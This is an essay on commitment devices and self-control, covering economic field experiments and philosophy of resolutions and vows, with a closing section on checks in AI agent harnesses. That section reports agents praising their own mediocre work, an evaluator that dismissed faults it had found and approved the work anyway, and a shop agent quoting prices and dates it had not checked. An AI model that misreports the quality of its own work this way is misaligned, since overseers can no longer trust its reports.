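An extra option can be harmful, even though people are free to ignore it. Strotz (1956) explained why in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Unless people discount the future at a constant rate, they will generally abandon the plan that looks best today, even if nothing unexpected happens.

Someone who doesn't foresee that they will change their mind becomes what Strotz calls a spendthrift, who keeps planning to save and keeps revising the plan. Someone who does foresee it can precommit, either by closing off the tempting option or by arranging a penalty for taking it. If neither is possible, they can choose the best plan that they will actually follow. For example, if they know they will take 60 today over 100 tomorrow, they can stop promising the 100 to their landlord.

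Thomas Schelling came to the subject from bargaining and war, where a general may burn the bridges behind his army to convince the enemy that it won't retreat. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with Circe's warning to Odysseus about the Sirens, in which she tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax and have himself tied to the mast if he wants to listen. Two of his other papers give everyday examples. *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* suggests giving someone else your car keys, ordering lunch in advance and booking a hotel room without a television. *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* mentions putting the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom, where you can't turn it off without getting up. People set up all of these while the temptation is weak.

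Economists call people sophisticated if they foresee their own reversals and naive if they don't. A naive saver has no reason to pay for a locked account, because she believes she will start saving next month. Only a sophisticated saver would ask for one. Many people are in between. They know they have a problem but underestimate it.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a woman with a k of 1 per day faces the choice described earlier, between 60 units and 100 units a day later. When the 60 units become available, she values the 100 at only 50, so she takes the 60.

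A fine for taking the 60 has to close that gap of 10. If she pays it on the spot, anything above 10 will do. If she pays it a day later, she discounts it by half, just as she discounts the 100, so it has to be above 20. In general, a fine of F that arrives after D days keeps her on course if

60 − F / (1 + D) < 50, which means F > 10 × (1 + D)

A fine charged after a week must therefore exceed 80, and one charged after 30 days must exceed 310. A penalty months away must be very large to deter someone this impatient.

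A large enough fine makes her wait for the 100, so she never pays it. If the fine is too small, she still takes the 60 and is worse off than with no device. An immediate fine of 5, for example, leaves her with 55.

She can easily make this mistake if she underestimates her own impatience. Suppose she expects her k to be 0.8 when the day comes. She then predicts that the 100 will be worth 100/1.8, or about 55.6, and that a fine of 5 will be enough to keep her waiting. Her k turns out to be 1, so she pays the fine. If she had expected a k below about 0.67, she would have predicted no reversal, not signed up, and kept the 5 units, so knowing only part of her impatience can leave her worse off than knowing none of it.

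### Savers, smokers, typists and clinic patients

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin ran one of the first large field experiments on commitment devices, with customers of a bank in the Philippines. They offered a randomly chosen group an account called SEED, which barred customers from withdrawing their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had picked. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only special feature.

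Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tried a harsher device, also in the Philippines. Smokers who signed the CARES contract paid money into an account for six months and then took a nicotine test. They got their money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity.

Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan studied data-entry workers in India who earned a fixed amount for each item they typed correctly. On some days the workers could set themselves a target. They got their normal pay if they reached it and half if they missed it, so for the same output, a target could lower their pay but never raise it.

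*Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2025) compared a financial stake with an ordinary appointment. The study recruited 1,232 men at bars and nightclubs in Zomba, Malawi, where local clinics offered free HIV tests without appointments. Some could stake half their payment for joining the study, about half a day's income, on visiting a clinic within two months. Others could book a test at a time and place of their choice, and received a phone call two days beforehand. A third group could do both, and a control group could do neither.

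In the table, the figures for SEED and CARES come from *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018), and the share of workers' choices that included a target comes from a list of 33 studies in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019).

| Device | Take-up | Effect of offering it | What happened to those who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED savings account | 28% | Savings rose by 81% | Half made no deposit after the first |
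| CARES smoking contract | 11% | 3 points more people quit | 66% failed the test and lost their money |
| Data-entry target | 36% | Output rose by about 2% | Most reached their targets |
| Stake on visiting a clinic | About 50% | Testing rose by 8 points | 64% lost their stake |
| Clinic appointment | 65% | Testing rose by 16 points | No money at stake |

The effects are averages over everyone who received the offer, including those who turned it down, so the effect on people who accepted must be larger. If CARES changed nothing for smokers who refused it, about 27 of every 100 who signed quit because of the contract (3 percentage points divided by the 11% who signed). That is a large effect for a cheap programme, but about two-thirds of those who signed kept smoking and also lost their money.

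The appointments in Malawi raised testing more than the stakes did, and nobody lost money on them. In the control group, 11 per cent of men had a test, and the offer of an appointment more than doubled that rate. Offering a stake as well added about two percentage points, which could be chance. Among men who had said they wanted to stake money, the offer of an appointment raised testing by nearly 20 percentage points, more than twice its effect on the others.

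An appointment is a very mild commitment device, since a man who misses it wastes the staff's time but pays no fine. The appointments also came with a reminder call, which the men with only a stake did not get, so part of their advantage may have come from helping men who would otherwise have forgotten. Derksen and colleagues doubt that the call explains the whole advantage. Of the men who received a call and had a test, 67 per cent came on the exact day of their appointment, whereas a reminder alone should have spread their visits over the following days or weeks.

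The men also had to want the test. Derksen and colleagues cite a study in which appointments did not increase COVID vaccination among people who were very reluctant to be vaccinated. Schelling's devices are for people whose present and later preferences conflict, and someone who doesn't want a vaccine now or later has no such conflict.

### Why few people ask for a device

If present bias is common and people know about it, many should want commitment devices. In the studies that Carrera and colleagues list, an average of only 22 per cent of participants accepted a contract that put their own money at risk. When the experimenters supplied the money, the average was 47 per cent.

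Naivety explains some of the refusals, but a sophisticated person may also refuse because she can't be sure that following the plan will still make sense later. A gym-goer who has staked $80 on making 12 visits this month will lose the money if she sprains an ankle in the second week. In a simple model by Carrera and colleagues, people who expect to give future benefits at least 80 per cent of their full weight don't want a contract if there is at least a one in five chance that a visit will take more effort than it is worth.

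Low demand is therefore poor evidence that commitment devices don't work, though it limits how many people they can help. A more serious criticism is that the wrong people sign up.

### People who sign up and lose their money

John tested a savings account with a penalty, again in the Philippines. All 913 people in the study drew up a savings plan for an expense such as school fees and received a free account with 100 pesos in it. A random half could also make the plan binding, which meant making a deposit every week or two and paying a penalty to charity if they defaulted. They chose the size of the penalty. A quarter were instead offered an account like SEED, and the rest got no further offer.

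Twenty-seven per cent of those offered the binding plan took it. By people's target dates, about 130 days later on average, the offer had raised bank savings by 429 pesos, or about $10, while the offer of the account like SEED had raised them by 148 pesos. The control group had saved 27 pesos on average. But 55 per cent of those with a binding plan defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of the defaulters stopped depositing right after opening the account, so they got almost nothing in return for the penalty.

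Most clients either stopped immediately or completed the whole plan, which bad luck can't easily explain. If illness or lost work had caused most of the defaults, people would have dropped out at various points. John suggests that many chose a penalty too small to overcome their impatience, as in the example with the fine of 5. People who seemed more aware of their bias were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less often.

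This evidence fits the theory well, but the measure of awareness is indirect, combining a test for inconsistent choices with questions about temptation. Some clients may instead have been too optimistic about their income or given in to a persuasive salesperson.

### People who sign up by mistake

Carrera and colleagues raise a different doubt, that many people who accept a contract may not have a self-control problem in mind. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks, and made the same offer with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits. Choosing the conditional $80 could not earn them more, but 64 per cent chose it at 8 visits, 49 per cent at 12 and 32 per cent at 16. Some members received the 12-visit contract at random, and it added about 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it.

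The members also had the opposite choice, between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made fewer visits than the threshold. Between 27 and 34 per cent chose the conditional payment. Nearly half of those who wanted the contract for more visits also wanted the one for fewer visits at the same threshold, and no consistent view of one's own weaknesses could justify wanting both.

People may simply have misjudged what the contracts were worth, or said yes to please the experimenters. Even random mistakes can produce a lot of apparent demand when few people really want something. Suppose 5 per cent of people want a contract, and everyone picks the wrong option 10 per cent of the time. The share who sign up is then

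0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

or 14 per cent, and about two-thirds of them didn't want it.

Many members also overestimated their self-control. On average they behaved as if future benefits counted for 55 per cent of their full value, but expected to behave as if those benefits counted for 84 per cent. When the researchers showed some members how often they had actually visited, and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate their visits, demand for the contracts fell by 8 percentage points. If members had been signing up because they understood their own weakness, this information should have raised demand.

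Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the 12-visit contract were $18.69 worse off on average, even after counting the health benefits of exercise. About a third missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off going, then crammed in visits at the end of the month. Paying every member $1.90 per visit would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently, because it gives everyone the same incentive every day.

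### How well the criticisms hold up

Losing a deposit isn't always a net loss. A smoker who fails the nicotine test after six months may have smoked less in the meantime, and the average loss under CARES was only 277 pesos, about $6. A contract that makes 27 in 100 people quit at that price is probably worth offering, even though most who sign it fail. This argument doesn't apply to the savers in John's study who paid a day's wage after a single deposit.

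Mistakes can't account for all of the demand either. In the Indian experiment, the workers who chose targets were largely those whose effort rose as payday approached. This link became stronger with experience. Random errors should not match workers' habits in this way. Data entry is also more predictable than a month of gym visits, and the stakes were a larger share of people's income. Both differences should make contracts more useful and careless choices rarer. John adds that the workers chose cautious targets.

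Carrera and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one gym and one kind of contract. Their estimate of the harm also assumes that people's long-run preferences are the right ones, which is open to dispute, as the case of the women who changed their minds about pain relief during labour showed. But this assumption favours commitment contracts, which are meant to help people act on their long-run preferences. Someone who sided with the gym-goer's wish to skip a workout would probably think even less of the contracts.

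### How strict to be, and who should enforce it

A designer who worries that a penalty is too weak can remove the option altogether, which some people seem to prefer. In an experiment by Beshears and colleagues, people put 39 to 46 per cent of the money they were given into an account when it had a penalty for early withdrawal, and 56 per cent when it didn't allow early withdrawal.

A stricter penalty does more harm if something goes wrong. Suppose an emergency may force the woman choosing between 60 and 100 to take the 60 and pay the fine. Ten days ahead, a fine of 11 is worth accepting as long as the chance of an emergency is below about 74 per cent. For a fine of 60, which would leave her with nothing, the chance must be below about 35 per cent. She should therefore choose a smaller fine if she is unsure what will happen to her, although being unsure how impatient she will be is a reason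 to choose a larger one.

The restriction also has to apply to the right choice. In John's experiment, the account similar to SEED restricted withdrawals, although people's main difficulty was making deposits. It was more popular than the binding plan, with 42 per cent take-up, but 79 per cent of those who opened it never made another deposit.

A commitment device depends on its enforcer. Ulysses' sailors had wax in their ears, so they could hear neither the song nor his pleading. A friend who agrees to hold someone's cigarettes is a weaker enforcer, because the smoker can argue with her and she may want one herself. An enforcer who profits from failure is worse still. Gyms sell flat-rate memberships to people who hope that paying in advance will make them exercise. In one study that John cites, fewer than a quarter of members went often enough to make the flat rate worthwhile, and the average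 member lost $600. John sent the savers' penalties to charity because many people in the area distrusted banks.

Exceptions make a commitment device safer, but people can argue about whether they apply. SEED let customers withdraw early in an emergency if they brought proof, such as a hospital bill, which is hard to produce on a whim. Schelling (1984) advises people to set clear limits and allow no exceptions. He also suggests requiring people to give notice before a relapse and letting them withdraw it.

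A notice period can work without a fine. Suppose the woman must ask for the 60 a day before it is due. At that point she still prefers the 100, so she doesn't ask. By the time her preference reverses, it is too late to ask. If she learns of an emergency two days before the 60 is due, she can still ask for it.

### Constraints that bind someone else

The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the model for a general theory of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and extended it to politics. Voters may be tempted to meddle with interest rates before an election, so they give control of them to a central bank. They also adopt a constitution that is hard to change, because they may be tempted to oppress a minority in a crisis.

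In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster partly took this back. People who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as future majorities who may disagree with them. A party that expects to lose the next election has good reason to make its laws hard to repeal, even if it trusts its own later judgement. Elster also distinguished constraints that people choose for the sake of a benefit from those that just happen to benefit them. The Indian workers typed more as payday approached, so a weekly payday may have helped them to keep working, but they hadn't chosen it for that purpose.

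The same doubt applies to some of the savings experiments. A woman who locks her money away until the school fees are due may be afraid that she will spend it, that her husband will, or that a cousin will ask for a loan she can't politely refuse. Researchers can't tell these motives apart by counting how many people open such an account, and only the first involves present bias.

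## Vows, resolutions and personal rules

Many people give up smoking just by resolving to, without staking money on it or asking a friend to hold their cigarettes, though not every such resolution succeeds. Ulysses had himself tied up because he didn't expect a resolution to be enough. It is hard to see why one ever is, since a smoker can drop hers whenever she likes without penalty.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks a resolution works by raising the stakes of each choice, while the philosopher Richard Holton thinks it works by stopping people from reconsidering.

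### Today's choice as a sign of later ones

On Ainslie's account, a person facing a temptation treats what she does now as evidence of what she will do in similar situations. If she smokes today, she expects to smoke tomorrow. She therefore stands to lose her whole prospect of quitting as well as the small benefit of skipping one cigarette.

Suppose the same woman, with a k of 1 per day, has to choose every three days, rather than once, between 60 units immediately and 100 units a day later. The table shows what each reward is worth to her on the first day.

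| Choice | The 60 | The 100 | Total so far if she always takes the 60 | Total so far if she always waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| In 3 days | 15 | 20 | 75 | 70 |
| In 6 days | 8.6 | 12.5 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| In 9 days | 6 | 9.1 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

If she considers today's choice alone, she takes the 60. She also takes it if she treats three choices as one decision, but with four she waits for the 100. She already prefers the 100 in each of the later choices, because they are some way off, and three of them together outweigh today's temptation. Grouping choices would not help an impatient exponential discounter. Both rewards would shrink in value by the same proportion from each choice to the next, so the option preferred today would also be preferred for the whole series.

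The rule's weakness is that making one exception looks even better than keeping it. If she takes the 60 today and waits on the other three occasions, the total is 60 + 20 + 12.5 + 9.1 = 101.6, against 91.6 for waiting every time. The rule can hold only if she doubts that she would stop at one exception.

The psychologist John Monterosso makes the same point with a thought experiment. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does today. Resisting today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. She has a reason to resist only if her future is still in doubt and she sees today's choice as a precedent.

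She also has to think today's choice sets quite a strong precedent. Waiting today leaves her 10 units worse off, while waiting on all three later occasions leaves her about 12 units better off in total than taking the 60 each time. If she will either keep the rule on all three or break it on all three, waiting today is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of keeping the rule by at least 10/12, or 83 percentage points. If she looks ahead to ten choices instead of four, the later gain is about 23 units and the chance has to rise by only about 44 points.

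People who rely on such rules have to decide which exceptions to allow. A smoker who is trying to quit does little damage by having a cigarette on her birthday, because she can't use that excuse again for a year, but she could use tiredness as an excuse most evenings. This is one reason "no cigarettes" is an easier rule to keep than "fewer cigarettes", which leaves her to argue with herself over each one.

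Ainslie also thinks rules have serious drawbacks. A single lapse can do a smoker far more harm than the cigarette, because it destroys her confidence that she will resist the next one. People may also give up on part of their lives to protect their confidence elsewhere. His example is a student who loses her nerve when she tries to speak in class and concludes that she just can't do it. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he adds that relying heavily on rules can make people rigid and compulsive. A runner might train on an injured knee because she worries more about breaking her training streak than about her knee.

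The experimental evidence for this theory is thin. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, and later André Hofmeyr and colleagues, found that people were only modestly more patient when they chose for a whole series at once. The experimenters also either tied the choices together or suggested that participants see the current choice as a sign of later ones, so these results don't show that people group their choices unprompted. Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann had 200 adults do a boring task twice, a week apart. Beforehand, participants showed little awareness that their first performance would change what they expected of themselves the second time. They had made no resolution, though, so this isn't a close test of the theory. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, note that economists have modelled hyperbolic discounting extensively but neglected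 the grouping of choices.

### Refusing to reopen the question

Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), defines a resolution as an intention meant to withstand contrary desires the person expects to have later. Like the plans Bratman describes, it settles a question in advance. Someone who switches restaurants on a whim is fickle, but someone who gives in to the desire she resolved to resist is weak-willed. Giving in isn't always weak-willed, though. If she resolved to go without water for two days just to see what it felt like, and became desperately thirsty after one, carrying on would be stubborn.

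Holton thinks people keep resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them, which takes effort. A smoker can remind herself that she has given up, and why. But she should not suspend her decision to reconsider it, because her craving is likely to distort her judgement. She probably can't stop thoughts of a cigarette from occurring to her, but she can avoid pursuing them, just as most people can go to work without thinking through every turn of the route.

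Walter Mischel's experiments with young children give this view some support. A child could ring a bell and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to return and get two. Children who could see the cookies did much worse, even when they saw only the two they would get for waiting. Many of those who waited longest distracted themselves by singing or inventing games, and one took a nap. Holton suggests that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider.

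Holton also argues that willpower is a separate faculty that tires like a muscle. The main evidence was a set of experiments in which people who had just controlled themselves in one task gave up sooner on another. This evidence now looks weak. When 23 laboratories repeated one such experiment with more than 2,000 people in 2016, the average effect was close to zero. People may still keep resolutions by refusing to reconsider them, but there is much less reason to think that doing so uses up a limited supply of willpower.

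Ainslie thinks a smoker who resists a cigarette does so because not smoking looks better once she counts everything at stake. Holton thinks she can resist even while smoking looks better. He objects that Ainslie's smoker needs two implausible beliefs: that she will give up for good if she refuses this cigarette, and that she never will if she smokes it. But the first cigarette is often the easiest to refuse, and many people quit only after several failed attempts.

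Ainslie's theory requires less certainty than this objection assumes, because refusing only has to improve the chances of the woman in the example. But since she is so impatient, it has to improve them by a lot. A smoker who has quit and relapsed three times could reasonably doubt that one cigarette makes a difference of 44 percentage points.

Holton's account has a similar difficulty. In later work, he treats a resolution as two intentions, one to act and one not to reconsider. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. Ainslie likewise regards refusing to think about a temptation as a short-term tactic. Sooner or later, the smoker will ask herself whether the effort is worthwhile and will then need a reason to go on.

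People may well use both methods, ignoring a craving for the few minutes it lasts and thinking about their record when they decide whether to keep going. But at the moment of temptation, Ainslie's account suggests that a smoker should remember what a lapse would mean, while Holton's suggests that she should avoid weighing up the choice at all. Holton cites research by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller that helps to reconcile the two. Thinking about the reward for holding out made people give in sooner if it was only slightly better than the alternative, but seemed to strengthen their resolve if it was much better. Remembering the stakes may therefore help a smoker who thinks her health for decades depends on this choice, but harm one who sees only a single cigarette.

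### Whether a promise to oneself can bind

People often describe a resolution as a promise to themselves. The philosopher Marcus Singer thought this could only be a figure of speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If one person has a duty to another, the second has a right against the first.
2. Anyone who has such a right can give it up and release the other person.
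3. Nobody can release herself from an obligation.

Singer argued that there are no duties to oneself. If a woman had such a duty, she could release herself from it, but he held that no one can release herself from a duty. He concluded that a "promise" to oneself merely expresses determination. Thomas Hobbes had similarly argued that a sovereign who can repeal the law at will is not bound by it.

Rosati (2011), in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, replies that a person can make a promise to herself even though she has the power to release herself from it, because she is bound until she uses that power. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, extends this to other duties to oneself and compares them with duties to very obliging people. For example, a man who has promised a friend a lift from the airport still has to go unless he asks to be let off, even if he knows the friend would agree.

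But he does have to ask, and someone who promises herself to stop drinking seems able to skip that step. If pouring a whisky counts as releasing herself, she can never break the promise. Rosati therefore sees the real difficulty as distinguishing release from breach. The philosopher Paul Schofield compares a person with such a duty to a prisoner who holds the keys to her own handcuffs.

Later philosophers have tried to show that releasing oneself from a duty to oneself is harder than it looks. Yuliya Kanygina argues in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021) that a release counts only if it is autonomous. A scientist who decides after careful thought to test a drug on herself can waive her duty not to harm herself, but a medical student who injects it out of bravado can't. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, suggests that people owe some duties to themselves in a particular role.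 A man who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper can't release himself just because he wants to play video games, since that desire isn't part of his outlook as a philosopher.

These replies work well for clear cases. Schaab also describes someone who promises himself to save up for a laptop and then gets a pay rise that lets him buy it immediately. He would have agreed in advance that a pay rise should end the promise, but the drinker would not have agreed that wanting a drink should end hers. So one reasonable test of a release is whether the person would have granted it before the temptation was near.

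But she has to apply the test herself, with the glass in her hand. Even if the promise binds her morally, that does not explain how it could stop her from drinking. To stop herself, she needs something like Ainslie's fear of setting a precedent or Holton's refusal to reconsider.

### What a public vow adds

Habib, in *Promises to the Self* (2009), points out that most churches give their clergy special duties and allow them to leave. A priest who could resign next month still has to take this Sunday's service. This supports Rosati's claim that people can have duties they are free to escape. But a priest has to resign openly, so everyone can tell resigning from failing to turn up, and a promise to oneself lacks this public way out.

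Singer's puzzle does not arise for a believer who makes a vow to God, because she can't release herself from what she owes to someone else. Religions have procedures for releasing people from vows. A Catholic nun who has taken perpetual vows needs the Church's permission to leave. Jewish law allows a panel of three to annul many personal vows if the person gives grounds, such as a circumstance she did not foresee. A vow to a community works similarly if its members are entitled to hold the person to it.

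Vowing in front of witnesses does less than promising someone. If a woman vows in front of her friends to run a marathon, she has not necessarily promised them anything. They may therefore have no right to insist that she run it and no power to release her, so the puzzle about self-release remains. But her friends will remember what she said, which makes it harder for her to decide later that she only meant a half-marathon.

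Some vows also change a person's status. Someone who marries or becomes a monk takes on a new role, and other people start to treat them differently. Leaving that role usually requires a formal step, such as a divorce, which gives the person time to reconsider.

A clear rule may even weaken the temptation to break it. Reuven Dar and colleagues studied Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath and flight attendants who smoke, but never on flights. Both groups had little urge to smoke at those times, despite strong cravings at others. But the flight attendants were also obeying their employer, and the Orthodox Jews lived among people who kept the same rule, so neither case shows what a private resolution could do.

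There is little good evidence on whether vows themselves change behaviour, partly because researchers can't assign people at random to marry or enter a monastery. They have mostly tested much smaller pledges. Katie Baca-Motes and colleagues (2013) studied 2,416 hotel guests. Those who made a specific commitment to reuse their towels, and received a lapel pin as a symbol of it, were over 25 per cent more likely to hang up at least one towel. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths with 21,506 people playing a tax game for money. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but the others had no clear effect. The guests had to keep their word for only a few days, and the players for only a few minutes.

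Felipe Kast, Stephan Meier and Dina Pomeranz ran a longer trial with small-business owners in Chile. Some owners joined groups where they could announce savings goals and have other members follow their progress. These owners made more than three times as many deposits as those without a group, and their average balance nearly doubled. In a second experiment, text messages about their progress worked about as well without meetings. The regular checks may have mattered more than the public announcement.

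The study that comes closest to testing a lifelong vow found no lasting benefit. Janet Rosenbaum (2009) compared 289 American teenagers who had pledged not to have sex before marriage with 645 who had not, matching them on more than 100 characteristics measured before the pledge. Five years later, the two groups were equally likely to have had premarital sex, and the pledgers were less likely to have used contraception. By then, 82 per cent of the pledgers denied having pledged.

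## Outside checks and divided work in AI agents

A smoker who makes a private resolution also decides whether a cigarette breaks it, so she can easily let herself off. An AI agent that judges its own work has a similar weakness, so engineers often have another model or ordinary software judge it instead. They also split long tasks into small steps, so that a check can catch a mistake before later steps depend on it.

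### Why long tasks defeat a reliable agent

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting through n steps is 0.99^n, which falls to half after 69 steps and to 37 per cent after 100. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula for the half-way point,

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

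where p is the accuracy per step.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to half |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets it take ten times as many steps, on average, before it makes an error, even though the gain barely changes its score on a test of short questions.

A harness can also raise accuracy by running each step three times and taking the answer that at least two attempts agree on. The chance that at least two are right is

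0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997

or 99.97 per cent. The half-way point rises to about 2,300 steps, at three times the cost.

The three attempts often won't go wrong independently, as this calculation assumes, because they come from the same model and start from the same text. If a note in the agent's files wrongly records that a delivery has arrived, all three attempts will probably rely on it. Suppose half of the agent's mistakes come from steps that the model always gets wrong. Voting can't correct those, so the half-way point rises only from 69 steps to about 136. Even a thousand attempts at each step would raise it only to 138.

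Voting also fails when the model is usually wrong. If it gets a yes-or-no question right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three attempts will be right only 35 per cent of the time.

Many real tasks are more forgiving than the formula implies, because the agent can undo a mistake. A coding agent can fix a bug it introduced an hour earlier. But a mistake that stays in the transcript can make the next steps less reliable.

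### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how well models carry out a plan, without testing whether they can make one. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model tested made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

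The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the transcripts so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the history contained more mistakes, and larger models were no less affected. People usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, but these models seemed to copy their own errors, much as the agents in the trading simulation copied their own past trades.

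Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training had made them aim to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation of the text. Removing their earlier reasoning from the transcript may also have helped. Leading models now usually reason this way, so they are probably less prone to the effect. But reasoning doesn't always protect an agent from a bad transcript, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 struggled to act on the right goal after taking over from a drifting agent.

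Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn and get the right total at least 80 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have been about 99.99 per cent accurate on each number.

Other remedies had mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total in every turn, some improved at first but then ran out of context, and others made new mistakes while rechecking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. That suits a running total, because the model needs only the latest figure, but it would work badly for an instruction given at the start of a project.

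Voting was tested on only one model, Gemma3 12B, and improved its results only marginally, probably because all the attempts at a step were based on the same transcript, including its mistakes.

### A million steps without an error

Voting worked far better in MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but their success rate dropped to zero with more disks.

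MAKER uses a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every attempt at a move. The prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. For each move, the software goes through the same procedure:

1. It sends the prompt to the model at least three times, and each reply proposes a move and the position that would result.
2. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone astray.
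3. It keeps collecting replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

No call sees the history of the game, so the model can't copy its earlier mistakes.

Waiting for a lead of three is much safer than taking a majority of three. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right one is

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

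When each reply has a 99 per cent chance of being right, MAKER's procedure makes an error about once in a million steps. Its chance of finishing a task without an error falls to half at about 670,000 steps, compared with 2,300 for a majority vote of three. It needs only 3.06 replies per step on average, because the first three usually agree. When they split two to one, MAKER collects more replies, while a majority vote accepts the answer with two votes.

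MAKER finished the puzzle without a mistake, even though GPT-4.1 mini made one roughly every thousand moves. A single attempt at each move would have produced about a thousand mistakes.

The model's errors were not fully independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, run twice, the model got no move wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted replies removed some of these shared errors.

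The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt already contains a correct strategy, the current position includes all the relevant information from earlier moves, and software can immediately check whether two answers match. A short program could also solve the puzzle without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this because they wanted to test whether models can follow a known procedure. They leave open how many important tasks people or models could break down so finely. A novel such as Trollope's *Doctor Thorne*, for example, could not have been written by giving each sentence to a different person who had seen only the previous one.

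### Separating the builder from the judge

Most software projects have no single correct next step, so a harness can't simply count matching answers. The agent's own opinion of its work is not much use either. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise what they have made, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Its *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a system that divides the work among three agents:

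- a planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification
- a generator, which builds the app one feature at a time
- an evaluator, which clicks through the running app as a user would and grades it

The planner leaves out most technical details, because a mistake in them would carry over into everything the generator builds.

Before each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on what "done" means. The generator starts writing code only after they agree. For one stage, a game's level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. If any of the evaluator's grades falls below the threshold, the stage fails and the generator gets a list of faults to fix.

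At first the evaluator was too lenient as well. It would find a real fault, then dismiss it as unimportant and approve the work. The engineer who designed the harness read its logs for judgements that differed from their own and rewrote its instructions over several rounds, so the evaluator's standards came partly from a person. This was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The evaluator still missed some bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly.

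The engineer compared this harness with a single agent by giving both the same one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version, which cost over 20 times as much, had more features and a playable game, though a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

This comparison is weak evidence that checking helps. It rests on one run of each system, and the person who designed the harness judged the results. The planner also gave the generator a far more ambitious specification than the single agent had. For the same money, the engineer could have run the single agent 20 times and kept the best game.

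The evaluator's logs are better evidence, because they record specific faults that the generator missed. In a later project to build a music program, with a newer model and a simpler harness, the evaluator found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music, since Claude can't hear.

A check also pushes the work towards whatever it measures. In related experiments on web design, a grading guide that mentioned museum quality made the designs look more alike. Scores generally rose with each version, but the engineer often preferred one from the middle of the run to the last.

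### Procedures and a manager in an AI-run shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is its second report on a small shop that a Claude agent called Claudius ran in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money in the first phase. When customers asked for a new product, it quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery date without checking either.

In the second phase, the agent's instructions required it to look up the price and waiting time before replying. Its quotes had higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic. Anthropic lists this among the changes that made the most difference and compares such procedures to an institution's memory of past mistakes. The shop also largely stopped having loss-making weeks.

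Like a surgical checklist, the procedure made Claudius do something it could already do, at the moment it mattered. But Anthropic had also given it newer models, a system for tracking customers and a display of what each item had cost. The staff were also getting tired of pressing it for discounts. The report therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the procedure.

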